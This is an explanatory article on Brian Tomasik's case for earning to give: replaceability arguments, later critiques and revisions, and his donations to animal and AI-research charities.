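# Brian Tomasik on earning to give and where and when to donate

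## Who Brian Tomasik is and how he came to earn money in order to give it away

Brian Tomasik (born 1987) is an American writer and researcher who studies how to reduce suffering. His website, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, has more than 130 essays on animals, ethics, consciousness and the far future. He was among the first people to argue online that some altruists should take a well-paid job mainly to donate much of the income, a practice now called earning to give. He did this himself as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013, then left to do research full time. Tomasik writes in his résumé that he has donated about $200,000 since 2009.

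The argument for earning to give depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens because of an act and what would have happened without it. Taking a sought-after charity job may have less impact than it seems to, because another good applicant could have done it well, but giving away half a salary may have a lot, because most people in the same office would have given little.

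### What he wants the money to do

In *Interview with Brian Tomasik*, Tomasik told Wiblin (2012) that he was first moved to do good by a speech that Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, gave at a local college in late 2000. (Wiblin was research director of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to altruists.) At that time Tomasik believed that animals could not consciously suffer. In spring 2005 he looked up the word "utilitarian" and found that it described the cost-benefit calculations about happiness and suffering that he had been doing for years. He began to read the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who persuaded him that he had been wrong about animals. He then set his priorities by the number of animals involved. By his count in 2012, about 24 billion farm animals were alive at any moment, and people killed at least a trillion fish a year.

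Tomasik's website grew out of school homework. In 2003 an English teacher made his class write 500 words a week, usually on a philosophical question, and Tomasik kept writing after the course ended. He recalls in *History of This Website* that he wrote to the British philosopher David Pearce in June 2006 with questions about Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative*. Pearce urged him to get a website and soon afterwards reserved a domain for him. Tomasik at first published there under the pen name Alan Dawrst.

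By his own description, Tomasik had until then been a very ordinary utilitarian like Singer. He thought happiness was important and creating new happy beings was a moral priority. He gave up this view during 2006, partly influenced by Pearce's writings and by a friend who held that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering. Tomasik came to think that no happy experience compares with an experience like torture. In 2008 he replaced "Utilitarianism" in the site's title with "Reducing Suffering", partly because he no longer held the conventional doctrine and partly because the old term put people off.

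Much of his writing since then deals with wild-animal suffering, the pain that animals in nature experience from hunger, disease, predation and other causes. He thinks it far exceeds the suffering on farms. He argues that many species produce far more young than can survive, and that nearly all of these die within days of birth, often painfully, so pain may well outweigh pleasure in nature as a whole. The strength of this argument depends on how much very young and very small animals feel. In a short introduction to his views, Tomasik calls the conclusion plausible, and more so if one counts insects, which he estimates number about ten billion billion.

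Scale is also why he worries about the future. He expects people to build artificial general intelligence within decades or centuries, and he thinks its starting conditions could shape life in our region of the universe for billions of years. If space colonisation follows, it could create astronomically more minds than Earth holds, some of them digital, and many of them might suffer. A risk of future suffering on an astronomical scale is called an s-risk. Tomasik advises two organisations that work on future suffering, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, and names both on the site's home page.

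These views were awkward for a donor. In November 2012 Tomasik was still waiting for a charity devoted to wild animals, and he told Wiblin that he would switch his donations to one once it existed.

### From pizza sales to a career plan

Tomasik started thinking about money through school fundraising. In an appendix to his essay *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money*, he recalls a high-school club, Youth Ending Hunger, that sold lollipops, bagels and pizza. Pizza raised the most, at about $150 a sale. But each sale required three to five helpers, permission to set up a table in the hallway and to leave class early, a pizza order, and about an hour of serving. He estimates that this took at least five to seven hours of people's time, not counting the accounts, so the club raised at most $30 per hour of work. A friend's father earned roughly $100 an hour, and Tomasik often wondered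 why the club didn't just ask him to donate an hour and a half's pay instead of selling pizza.

Tomasik next began thinking about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if you hadn't taken the job. This was in December 2004, when he heard that a friend had quit a corporation the friend considered "evil". He doesn't spell out his reasoning, but presumably it was that the corporation would hire somebody else and carry on. Around 2005 he was applying the same reasoning to charities. If he took a paid job at a nonprofit, he would displace someone else who was willing to do it.

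Replaceability makes a charity job look less valuable and a corporate job less harmful, but it gives nobody a reason to seek a high salary. Tomasik found one in the summer of 2005 in Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which argues that well-off people ought to give far more than they do to relieve suffering and prevent deaths in poor countries. He learned from it how much good money could do. He also remembers an optimistic estimate from about then that $500 spent on certain HIV-prevention programmes could save a life.

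Around the same time, Tomasik came across a passage by Jack Norris, co-founder of the American animal charity Vegan Outreach. Norris complained that many activists see money as evil, and asked them to think how many leaflets vegans could buy and hand out with more of it. He came close to describing earning to give when he said that a person whose job has nothing to do with animal rights, but who pays for the movement's materials, does much to help animals.

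Tomasik acted on the idea almost at once and started researching high-earning careers in fall 2005, his first term at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania. He wrote "Choosing a Utilitarian Career" that December and a shorter and (he says) more pedantic document, "Utilitarian Career Choice", in 2006. His summer jobs changed too. In 2005 he compiled a list of sweatshop-free manufacturers for a New York labour and religious coalition, and the next summer he interned for a congressman. By 2007 he was an actuarial intern at the consulting firm Watson Wyatt, and around then he passed two actuarial exams.

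He knew that his activist friends would find a corporate career odd, so he often explained his choice, including in a fall 2007 college newspaper article headlined "Making Money and Making Change Not Mutually Exclusive". In it, he treated the good that donations could do as a minimum that any career plan not aimed at money would have to beat. He acknowledged that funding activism to get governments to spend more on similar causes might do more good than direct gifts. Tomasik (2014) later annotated the article in *Making Money Making Change*, and by March 2014 he no longer completely agreed with it.

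The conclusion suited Tomasik. Before 2005 he had assumed that he would have to work for an activist organisation, although he loved mathematics more and thought political activism less stimulating than "geeky work" at a company. An argument deserves a little distrust when it supports the career its author would have preferred anyway, but Tomasik is open about his preference. He writes that he was happy to learn he might not have to choose.

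### Four years at Bing

Tomasik chose software over finance largely because of timing. Starting salaries in software were high, often higher than in finance or consulting, though they grew more slowly afterwards. He already suspected that he might work for only a few years and then "retire" to write independently, and in a short career the starting salary matters much more than how fast it grows. Software also required no further study, unlike law and medicine, which would have taken years. He also liked the option of founding a startup later, because the expected earnings (the average over all possible outcomes, including failure) were very high.

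Tomasik joined Microsoft in 2009, after earning his degree in computer science. He worked in the Core Ranking division of Bing, the company's search engine, which worked on improving the main list of search results. He built three of Bing's production ranking algorithms from start to finish, each over several months, and they served more than five billion searches a month on Bing and Yahoo. He enjoyed the job, and told Wiblin that it was a lot like being a scientist without the messy lab work and that his team gave him a great deal of freedom. Microsoft also matched each employee's donations to charity, up to $12,000 a year.

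So he did not leave because earning to give had worn him down. He discusses another altruist, Simon K, who gave it up because business work didn't interest him, because he doubted that the organisations he cared about could use more money, and because he found it hard to socialise with colleagues who didn't share his values. None of these problems troubled Tomasik much, and he found that he tended to become friends with coworkers at Microsoft by debating philosophy with them.

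He gives two reasons for leaving. First, he had too many topics to study before he could tell how to do good with his donations at all, and Tomasik adds in *My Donations Past and Present* that a full-time job had limited how much research he could do himself. Second, people repeatedly told him his writing and thinking were good enough that he should consider doing that work directly, as his comparative advantage (what he was best suited to do relative to other people).

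Both reasons are implicit in the 2012 interview. Tomasik was already giving money to one kind of charity while waiting for a better kind to exist. He also told Wiblin that his website, a spare-time project with 120,000 visits since 2007, was the best thing he had ever done for its cost. That belief gave him good reason to reconsider his job.

In 2013, after four years, he left and began the "retirement" he had imagined in college. He helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing suffering in the long-run future that later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. He returned to commercial software only briefly, in 2015, when he built a model to predict Seattle house values for the property startup FlyHomes.

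### Who had the idea, and who named it

Tomasik's reputation as a pioneer owes much to Jeff Kaufman, who was himself earning to give. Kaufman (2012), in *Earning to Give*, describes working as a programmer at Google and donating to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. In September 2012 he looked for the origin of the idea. Kaufman (2012), in *History of "Earning to Give"*, reported that the oldest version he could find was Tomasik's 2006 essay for activists, and asked readers whether he was missing anything.

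Within two weeks, a reader had sent Kaufman a passage from *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), in which the philosopher Peter Unger argues that many academics do serious wrong by staying in their pleasant jobs. Unger thinks a professor of corporate law, for instance, should join a top firm and give away most of her much higher income. In August 2013 Kaufman added Norris's 2004 passage because Tomasik had told him he got the idea partly from it.

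Later that month Kaufman (2013), in *History of Earning to Give II*, published a letter that a recent graduate had sent to Singer around 1998. The graduate lived on about $20 a month and worked unpaid for Food First, a charity concerned with world hunger. The graduate asked whether it would be better to take a six-figure job at the bank Chase Manhattan if a small part of the salary could pay for someone else to do the charity work. Singer answered yes, for anyone strong enough to resist becoming like their colleagues. Kaufman (2013), in *History of Earning to Give III*, discussed John Wesley, the eighteenth-century founder of Methodism. Wesley told his followers to gain, save and give all they could, and he lived on 28 pounds a year while his income rose from 30 pounds to 1,400.

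Tomasik still has a narrower claim to originality. Kaufman credits him with dramatically expanding Norris's idea and with the first discussion of replaceability that Kaufman had found. The letter to Singer comes close, but the graduate was asking whether money could buy a substitute. Tomasik's point is that a substitute is often already available among the other applicants, whether or not anybody donates. The entry on Tomasik at the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources), overstates his originality. It describes his 2006 essay as the "first explicit articulation" of the argument for earning to give and cites Kaufman's first post, but that post now includes both Unger and Norris.

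Tomasik claims less than that. He says that he came up with the argument on his own, but that many people seem to have done the same, including at least three friends who had already taken this path for similar reasons. He also does not think the principle is new, and quotes the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on a very old puzzle in economics, about a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen when the pay for an extra hour of legal work would hire someone there for five hours. His claim to have come up with the argument on his own is slightly at odds with what he told Kaufman about Norris, but both accounts can probably be true. By Tomasik's own chronology, he was thinking about replaceability some months before he read Norris, who then reinforced what he was learning from Singer about the value of money.

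The name "earning to give" dates from August 2012. 80,000 Hours began in 2011 as a volunteer organisation, according to *Professor Will MacAskill*, a University of Oxford interview with one of its founders. It brought the idea to a wide audience as "professional philanthropy". Kaufman (2012) objected in *Professional Philanthropy* on 15 August that the phrase made people think of someone already rich who gives money away as a full-time job. He had also long taken the short form, "pro-phil", to mean professional philosophy. He asked for a better name, and Tomasik suggested "Earning to Give" or "Earning to Donate" on a mailing list. By 19 August its members had agreed on "earning to give". Niel Bowerman, also active in effective altruism, had independently thought of "earn to donate".

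A 2013 *Washington Post* article helped make the term "earning to give" widely known. Two years later, 80,000 Hours recommended the path to far fewer people, and the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* quotes MacAskill admitting that pushing it so heavily had been "a marketing strategy".

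## The argument for earning to give and the cases where it fails

Tomasik's case for earning to give was always more complicated than the popular version. He first wrote his essay for activists in 2006 and revised it until 2019, by which time it gave more space to the exceptions than to the argument.

The argument's first step is that a charity with a fixed budget will fill its vacancy anyway, so a new employee adds only the difference between their work and that of the person it would otherwise have hired. The second step is that a large donation is nearly all extra money, because few people in well-paid jobs give much.

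### How much a hire adds

Suppose Alice and ten other people apply to an advocacy group for a job as campaign coordinator, and Alice gets it. She feels good about her work, but forgets that one of the others would have done much of it in her place. If that person would have been 90% as productive, Alice adds only 10% of what she accomplishes in the job.

This assumes that the runner-up then does nothing useful. More likely, someone good enough to come second gets a job at another charity and displaces someone weaker there. Tomasik traces these displacements across a whole sector in a deliberately unrealistic model, where all the nonprofits rank applicants in the same order and have a fixed number of jobs at fixed pay. A newcomer who gets a job then ultimately displaces the lowest-ranked person employed in the sector. For example, three jobs might otherwise go to people who produce 10, 8 and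 5 units of good work. If you would produce 9 and you take a job, the sector loses the person who produces 5, so you add 4 units, even if the rival you beat for your job would have produced only 1 unit less than you.

Tomasik thinks the true gain is probably smaller than this. The person who drops out won't always be the weakest, and a talented recruit may get higher pay, which leaves less money for hiring others. The model also assumes that whoever drops out goes on to have no net effect on the world.

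Budgets and wages change in practice, and a standard labour-market model allows for that. When one more person looks for charity work, pay falls slightly, so charities employ slightly more people in total. How many more depends on how readily workers leave when pay drops. In jobs that nearly anyone could do, they probably leave readily, so the newcomer mostly replaces somebody. Where workers are slower to leave, a newcomer may add a sizeable fraction of a job. Tomasik doesn't choose one figure for all careers, but tells readers to consider how far replaceability applies to the job they have in mind.

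Donations can create whole jobs. Tomasik lists typical American nonprofit salaries from around 2014: about $30,000 for a communications post at the Humane Society of the United States, $42,000 for a research assistant at the Brookings Institution, and $118,000 for a senior legal adviser at Human Rights Watch. On salary alone, someone who gave $90,000 a year could fund three communications posts like that one, but not a legal adviser. Payroll taxes and office space add to the cost.

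He adds that earning keeps options open. Money remains useful if you change your mind about which cause is best, and moving from business to activism is easier than the reverse. He writes that nonprofits would love to hire a former McKinsey consultant, but McKinsey may be wary of a former animal activist.

### 360,000 cases of blindness

Tomasik had already put numbers on the argument as a student. In *Making Money and Making Change Not Mutually Exclusive*, Tomasik (2007) imagined a graduate who has an average of $200,000 a year left after tax and living costs and donates it all for 45 years, giving $9 million in total. The Fred Hollows Foundation, which works in poor countries, said that $25 would prevent one case of blindness, so the donations would prevent 360,000 cases. A graduate who worked at a nonprofit and had $30,000 a year left to donate would prevent 54,000, about a seventh as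 many.

He admitted that this was "naïve division", which ignored inflation and investment returns. He defended it by arguing that there are many cost-effective causes, so a donor can always move to another if extra money does less and less good within one.

By 2014 Tomasik thought the $25 figure was too low to be believable. Raising it to $250 per case would cut both totals by nine-tenths, but the high earner would still prevent nearly seven times as many cases. His other doubt, that jobs might be less replaceable than he had suggested, weakens the comparison more. The comparison relies heavily on replaceability because it counts only the nonprofit worker's donations, not the work itself. He still thought that people considering low-level nonprofit jobs should probably earn to give instead, if they could make a lot of money in an industry that did no social harm.

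The $9 million also left out investment growth, which he included in a more elaborate estimate the same year. In *Donatable-Wealth Calculator*, Tomasik (2007) estimated that a person could donate from under $10 million to around $40–60 million, depending on the career. An accompanying computer program tended to give results about twice as big. These figures are future values, or what the money would have grown to by a later date, and he now calls them too optimistic. He had assumed that investments would return 12% a year, and would now use 5–8%. Someone who invests $10,000 a year for 45 years ends up with about $13.6 million at 12%, but only $1.6 million to $3.9 million at 5–8%.

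An employer match offers a more dependable boost. Tomasik points out that if a company matches gifts up to $10,000 a year, an altruist who works there in effect earns an extra $10,000 tax-free. He later looked for the employers with the largest limits. *Employers with Huge Matching-Donations Limits* lists only limits above about $60,000, which is five times what Microsoft offered him.

| Employer | Added per dollar given | Most it adds per employee per year |
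|---|---|---|
| Soros Fund Management | $3 | $300,000 |
| Arch Insurance Group | $1 | $200,000 |
| W. K. Kellogg Foundation | $2 | $200,000 |
| BHP Billiton | $2 | $100,000 |
| Rockefeller Foundation | $3 | $90,000 |
| Ford Foundation | $3 | $90,000 |

Soros's donation match impressed Tomasik so much that he wrote a separate appeal, *Donate 400K per Year by Working at Soros Fund Management*. An employee who gave $100,000 would direct $400,000 to charity, and all full-time staff were eligible, including programmers and lawyers. But few people could follow this advice. A friend of his found only 238 Soros employees on LinkedIn, 16 of them in IT. At Arch, an employee would have to give $200,000 to get the full match, and Tomasik doubted that anyone but very senior staff could.

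Foundations raise a stranger problem, because the match comes out of money the foundation would otherwise have granted. If only the match mattered, you would do more good at a foundation whose grants you think are poor, but your own work there is worth more if its grants are good. The two effects roughly cancel in Tomasik's example, where you do the job 10% better than your replacement would and your pay after living costs is 10% of your value to the foundation.

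### What a donation really buys

Donors can overestimate their impact in the same way as Alice. Suppose your donation allows Organisation X to hire Bob, a research analyst, for $40,000. Without it, he would have worked at Organisation Y for $30,000 and produced 1.0 unit of value. At X he produces 1.3. Y fills his position with Chris, who produces 0.6 and would otherwise have done something non-altruistic. Your donation therefore adds (1.3 + 0.6) − 1.0 = 0.9 units, rather than the full 1.3 you might credit to it.

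So your $40,000 bought about 30% less than it seemed to. Tomasik doesn't think the gap is huge, though it depends on the numbers. If Chris had also come from a good charity, you would have to follow the chain further.

The gap can be much bigger when the employee is a potential donor. Tomasik's example is Nick Cooney, an animal advocate whom he considers talented enough to earn over $100,000 in business. If Cooney would have given $75,000 a year to animal charities from a business career, but instead takes a $25,000 salary from one of them, he costs the movement $100,000 a year. Most charity staff cost less than this. Tomasik thinks many talented people show their commitment by accepting low pay, and would have given little if they had gone into business and picked up their colleagues' habits.

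Grants can be replaceable too, since another funder might have paid for the same project. Donations have the fewest hidden downsides when they buy things like advertising and supplies, which take no one away from other good work. But Tomasik thinks the most important work is mainly research into which causes deserve priority, which requires many skilled people.

### When he advises against it

Tomasik advises people with exceptional talent for reducing suffering to use it, whether or not the work pays. He guesses that some academics are 3, 5 or 20 times as productive as their colleagues, and that some nonprofit leaders are many times as influential as others in similar posts. A small advantage can be enough in some jobs, such as fundraising, where someone slightly better than the next candidate might bring in millions of extra dollars over a lifetime. He warns readers to allow for the common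 tendency to think oneself above average.

Paying someone else to do the work also has drawbacks that the simple argument leaves out. The donor has to find a person, come to trust them, explain what is needed and keep them motivated. An informal arrangement may mean paying tax twice, and setting up a charity to avoid this requires paperwork. For a new or unusual cause, there may be nobody to hire. Tomasik says he has learned that people almost always do what they want, so a donor should expect to choose among existing projects and may have to do an unusual one personally.

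Knowledge may be scarcer than money. By Tomasik's rough figures, business may pay 3, 5 or 15 times as much as charity work, but the best use of a donation may do 20, 50 or 100 times as much good as another. A few years of research that led to a much better cause could easily be worth more than a lawyer's salary. He counters that donors can befriend or hire experts. Experts help only if the donor can recognise good advice, though, and Tomasik left Microsoft partly because he had too much to learn about where to give.

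Some industries do enough harm to cancel much of the good that an employee's donations do. Tomasik names military companies, and firms that speed up artificial intelligence or other risky technologies. Replaceability reduces the harm that one employee adds, but he thinks enough harm remains that people should avoid the worst industries.

Finally, high earners may get used to being rich. Tomasik's argument assumes that donors live as frugally as they can, buying good clothes, for example, only if their careers need them. He suggests that donors who doubt their resolve commit the money early through a donor-advised fund. He also thinks it is hard to recruit people to earning to give, because less dedicated altruists are more likely to drift away from giving, while the most dedicated tend to be good at direct work and so have less reason to earn.

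### Are jobs really replaceable?

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn disputes the first step of the argument, writing that many firms don't have a fixed number of vacancies. The trading firm Jane Street, for instance, hires every qualified person it can find, so someone who joins displaces nobody. Kuhn mainly objects to using replaceability to excuse work in unethical industries. If a harmful firm hires this way, each recruit lets it do more harm.

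Kuhn also thinks replaceability fails in an ordinary labour market. He uses the fraction D/(S + D), where S measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay and D how strongly employers' demand does. He interprets this as the share of the gains that goes to applicants, but in the same model it is also the fraction of a job that one extra worker adds. It is small when S is large, the case Tomasik emphasises, and approaches one when D is large, the case Kuhn emphasises. When S and D are equal, an extra worker adds half a job. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied to Kuhn with a range of 0.2 to 0.8.

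Kuhn's last objection is that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out who would have replaced whom. Paul Christiano, who had written his own analysis of replaceability, answered that this is no reason to assume that each recruit adds a whole job. He also doubted the Jane Street example, because firms can raise their standards as more good people enter finance, so a recruit to one firm may still keep somebody else out of the industry. That seems right, and it would make replaceability a matter of degree.

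The degree of replaceability affects the value of both direct work and donations. The scarcer good applicants are, the more you add by taking a charity job, and the less your donation buys, because another good worker costs more to hire. Anyone who overestimates replaceability will therefore undervalue direct work and overvalue donations. Aaron Tucker made a similar point in a comment on Kuhn's post, arguing that if firms can't find enough good people, top charities probably can't either.

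Todd had told Kuhn that 80,000 Hours never claimed that replaceability cancels the harm of a bad job. But the organisation later admitted, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), that in its early days it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It apologised because it feared it had put people off good jobs at charities, including its own. It noted that charities often find it hard to hire, and that their first choice may be much better than their second.

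But 80,000 Hours still thought that someone who gives away 30% or more of their income adds money that charities very likely would not have received otherwise, though it no longer considered this the best argument for earning to give. Its preferred arguments, none of which depends on charity workers being interchangeable, were that some people are unusually good at making money, that donors can switch quickly to whatever cause is most urgent, that there is good research on where to give, and that well-paid jobs often teach useful skills.

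### Motivation, and money against talent

Simon K (2015) accepted the theory of earning to give but found that he was bad at putting it into practice. *Why I stopped Earning to Give* describes his two and a half years in the mergers and acquisitions team of a Swedish industrial conglomerate. He could work long hours and do routine tasks well, but he struggled with work that needed imagination, such as deciding which companies to buy, because it hardly mattered to him in the big scheme of things. He concluded that he would always lose to people who found the business interesting in itself.

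Tomasik treats enjoyment of work as a matter of temperament. He can get excited about almost any topic he knows is useful, and says coding can be one of the most enjoyable experiences in life. He agrees that people who love their work may be several times more productive than those who don't, but still advises anyone who is unsure to try earning to give first.

Their disagreement about funding is harder to explain by personality. Simon K had chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, and was involved with the Foundational Research Institute, so his values were fairly close to Tomasik's. Yet he could think of only a couple of organisations, each with fewer than five full-time staff, that he would rather fund than save his money. He worried that a group with slightly different values might do harm with his donation. Tomasik replied that the charities he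 wanted to support were mostly short of money.

Tomasik quotes a broader forecast by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that effective altruists would become "disproportionately well funded" in the long run and would lack suitable people more than money. That would count against earning to give, except perhaps for the very highest earners. In 2015 Tomasik was unsure whether he agreed. Most of the organisations he worked with or supported still needed money, though a few others needed talent more. But he accepted that most altruists should do something other than earn to give, because one high earner can pay for many people's work. He also thought, from his own experience, that impressive work tends to attract money. Writing and outreach can also persuade other people to give to a cause. He credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, along with earlier work by others, with leading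 to a $10 million donation from Elon Musk in 2015.

Tomasik concludes that the choice depends on whether money or good charities are scarcer. If there are plenty of effective charities but too little money, he recommends earning money or persuading others to give. If there is plenty of money but too few good charities, he recommends working to improve the charities. If the two are roughly in balance, he thinks people should do whichever they are better suited to than other altruists are.

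### Earning to give in 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky's forecast now looks accurate for the causes that the richest donors favour. Coefficient Giving, the movement's dominant grant-maker, made roughly $840 million of grants in 2025, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Far more may come from the co-founders of the AI company Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that all seven have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, or more than 130 times what Coefficient Giving granted in 2025. Charities can't spend this money until it is given, however, and its value depends on the share price. Many of the company's employees may also become large donors, but they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until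 spring 2027.

According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, 80,000 Hours now recommends direct work or advocacy for most people because of a shortage of talent. It still considers earning to give a strong option for people who have rare high-earning skills or are a poor fit for direct work, which is close to Tomasik's rule. In *Donations, The Fifth Year*, a small donor considers using savings to fund the weekly meetups they already run, but is "very suspicious" that the thing they love doing would also be the best use of the money.

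Critics have raised a different objection since the fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was the best-known person earning to give. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, puts the fraud at $8 billion and argues that promises to give away billions don't excuse reckless greed. The replaceability argument doesn't excuse the fraud either, since there is little reason to think someone else would have committed it. This objection applies to anyone who treats future donations as permission to do harm now, but much less to a programmer who gives away half a salary.

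Tomasik's rule can also lead to different answers for different causes. Jacobin counts nearly $490 million in 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving for long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million for global health and development. One more software engineer's donations would be hardly noticeable beside sums like these, but they could matter much more to a small charity that large donors overlook. Tomasik's example of a charity short of money was the Humane Slaughter Association, which works to make the killing of farm animals less painful.

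## Where he gave and why he changed recipients

During his years at Microsoft, Tomasik gave $12,000 a year, the most the company would match, and the money went to three organisations. He usually changed recipients because he had begun to doubt whether a charity's work reduced suffering at all, or had found something that seemed to do more. He seldom changed because a charity had become worse at its work. He wrote up this history in 2014 on his site, Reducing Suffering.

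| Year | Recipient | His own money | His reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Vegan Outreach | A few hundred dollars in all | It seemed to create vegetarians very cheaply |
| 2009 | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) | $12,000 | He could earmark the gift for research closer to his concern with suffering |
| 2010–2011 | Vegan Outreach | $12,000 a year | He feared that SIAI did net harm, and wanted to spread concern for animals |
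| 2012 | Vegan Outreach, for online vegetarian advertising | $12,000 | Nick Cooney's figures on such adverts impressed him |
| 2013 | Animal Charity Evaluators | $12,000 | He expected a dollar to do more there than at the charities it recommended |

SIAI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied how to make very advanced AI safe. According to the EA Forum, Tomasik sat on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators from 2012 to 2015, but his entry for 2013 doesn't mention the role.

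A later compilation, *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (riceissa, 2018), mostly matches Tomasik's account. It lists $36,000 from him to Vegan Outreach, $12,000 to Animal Charity Evaluators and $26,010 to MIRI. The first two figures match exactly, but the third is $14,010 more than one year's gift of $12,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors* page includes matching funds in donors' totals, so Microsoft's match may account for some of the difference, but there is no evidence that it does. Tomasik's own figures also vary a little. In 2011 he said he gave about $15,000 a year. He later put his 2010–2012 gifts to Vegan Outreach at about $80,000 including the match, but three years of matched $12,000 gifts would total $72,000.

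### Choosing a charity in public

By July 2009 Tomasik, who had planned to invest his earnings and give later, had decided it would be better to start sooner. In *Charities*, a thread on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, Tomasik (2009) announced that he would have at least $15,000 a year to give and asked charities what they could do with the money that they couldn't do otherwise. He most wanted to promote concern for wild animals, but he knew of no organisation that did so, and he offered seed money to anyone who would start one. Failing that, he was considering Vegan Outreach, campaigns for humane slaughter, and SIAI.

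He had already estimated that each dollar given to Vegan Outreach prevented between 2 and 358 slaughters. For comparison, he took a campaign to bring birds under the US Humane Methods of Slaughter Act. Americans slaughtered about 9 billion chickens a year, so over 20 years or more the law would affect roughly 200 billion. If it made slaughter a quarter less painful, that would equal preventing 50 billion slaughters. He then supposed that $10 million would raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points:

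(50 billion × 0.5) ÷ $10 million = 2,500 slaughters per dollar

This is about seven times his upper figure for Vegan Outreach. The 50 points, a guess, are the weakest part. The $10 million was close to what a Californian ballot campaign had raised, but left out the work of its volunteers. The comparison also favours the campaign, because a new vegetarian spares animals a whole life on a farm as well as the slaughter.

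Tomasik didn't choose the recipient that the number favoured. He called welfare reform the safe option with a low expected value, because he thought leaflets did more to change attitudes in the long run. Two weeks later, after a discussion mostly in private emails, he was leaning towards SIAI, and by mid-August he had committed to it for a year. He argued that research could overturn his whole view of what to do, as learning that animals feel pain had once done. He was also influenced by the number of beings that might exist in the future.

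He held this view although he doubted SIAI's central scenario. In a blog post that December, he gave a very low probability to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people, but compared preparing for one to wearing a seat belt. SIAI was also unusually willing to let donors earmark their gifts. *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009) describes how donors could pay for a particular paper. One on anthropics (how to reason from the fact that you exist to observe anything) would cost $5,960, including about two months of a researcher's time. Anyone giving $1,000 could discuss a new topic.

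### Arepo's objections

In mid-August, when Tomasik had already committed himself, a forum member called Arepo argued that Tomasik trusted rough numbers too readily. Arepo listed the possible errors in the estimate for Vegan Outreach's leaflets and assigned a factor to each to show how quickly errors compound.

| Possible problem | Multiply by |
|---|---|
| The charity overcounts the people it converts | 1/10 |
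| Distribution costs rise as it hands out more leaflets | 1/2 |
| Leaflets already reach everyone they could persuade | 1/20 |
| Paper and ink harm the environment | 9/10 |
| Fewer farm animals with good lives come into existence | 14/15 |
| Each leaflet comes with less human contact | 1/4 |
| Veganism provokes a backlash | 4/5 |
| Volunteers have less time for other good work | 9/10 |

The product is 0.000378, so a result that Tomasik estimated would cost $1 might cost $2,645. Even with his upper figure of 358 slaughters prevented per dollar, preventing one would then cost about $7. Arepo meant this as a worst case, and still thought Vegan Outreach was probably an extremely good cause.

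Tomasik accepted some of the criticism. For instance, his figures left out volunteers' unpaid work, so extra money would buy fewer leaflets than he had assumed. But he had already given a reason to doubt such a steep discount. If there is a 10% chance that an estimate is at most ten times too high, the expected value is at least a hundredth of the estimate, or 26 times Arepo's figure, however bad the other cases are.

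Arepo wrote a separate, longer list of factors for SIAI, including 1/8 because other donors might fund the work anyway and 1/100 because solving the AI problem might turn out to be a poor use of resources. Sixteen of the factors multiply to about one in 29 million. Tomasik agreed with several of them, but replied that even a multiplier of 10<sup>-15</sup> would leave work on the future far ahead of a charity like Fred Hollows, because work on the future could affect so many beings. Arepo called this "obviously the key point".

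If Tomasik was right, practical doubts of this kind hardly matter, since Arepo would have had to be about 35 million times more pessimistic to reach the multiplier that Tomasik said he could tolerate. But this reply works only if the gift makes the future better. If the gift makes the future worse, the same enormous numbers apply to the harm it does.

### Good or harm?

By 2010 Tomasik, who cares mainly about suffering, was worried about SIAI's aim of preventing human extinction, because human survival also creates the chance of spreading suffering through space. He also wasn't sure that a "friendly" AI, one with goals that suit humanity, would lead to less suffering than a "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A friendly AI built by people who love wilderness might fill other planets with wild animals. Arepo's list had counted the possibility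 that extinction might be good only as a factor of 3/4, but Tomasik thought it was reason enough to move his donations.

By 2014 he had changed his mind again and thought MIRI's work on friendliness might benefit people with very different values by helping them compromise. He admitted that his views on MIRI had gone "back and forth, back and forth".

He began to doubt vegetarianism because some meat production, especially beef, may reduce the number of wild animals through its use of land, so eating less of that meat could leave more animals suffering in nature. Climate change could reverse this conclusion, and he doesn't claim to know which effect is larger. In 2009 the same uncertainty made him reluctant to support New Harvest, a charity promoting meat grown from cells. Such meat would reduce farming without doing as much to spread concern for animals.

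He also worried that vegetarian campaigns, by persuading people that humans should stop exploiting animals, might lead them to conclude that humans should leave nature alone. In 2009 he guessed that few of Vegan Outreach's converts would think this way. By 2014 he took the risk more seriously, because the new vegetarians and vegans he met outside rationalist circles were always environmental preservationists, and they were usually more appalled by his views on wild animals than meat-eaters were. This is only his impression, and he allowed that liberal politics might explain both attitudes. He has remained a lacto-vegetarian.

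In 2014, Tomasik summed up his verdicts on past causes in a table. It includes environmental groups because before 2005 he had encouraged his parents to give to them.

| | Environmental preservation | Vegetarian outreach | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net impact | Often probably negative, sometimes probably positive | Positive, with high variance | Very positive, with high variance |
| Good effects | Saving resources may help future cooperation | Spreads the idea that animal suffering matters | Research on questions that could change how to reduce suffering |
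| Bad effects | Preserves habitats and the suffering in them, and spreads the idea that nature is valuable in itself | May increase support for preserving wilderness | Much of the ethics it promotes neglects suffering or conflicts with reducing it |
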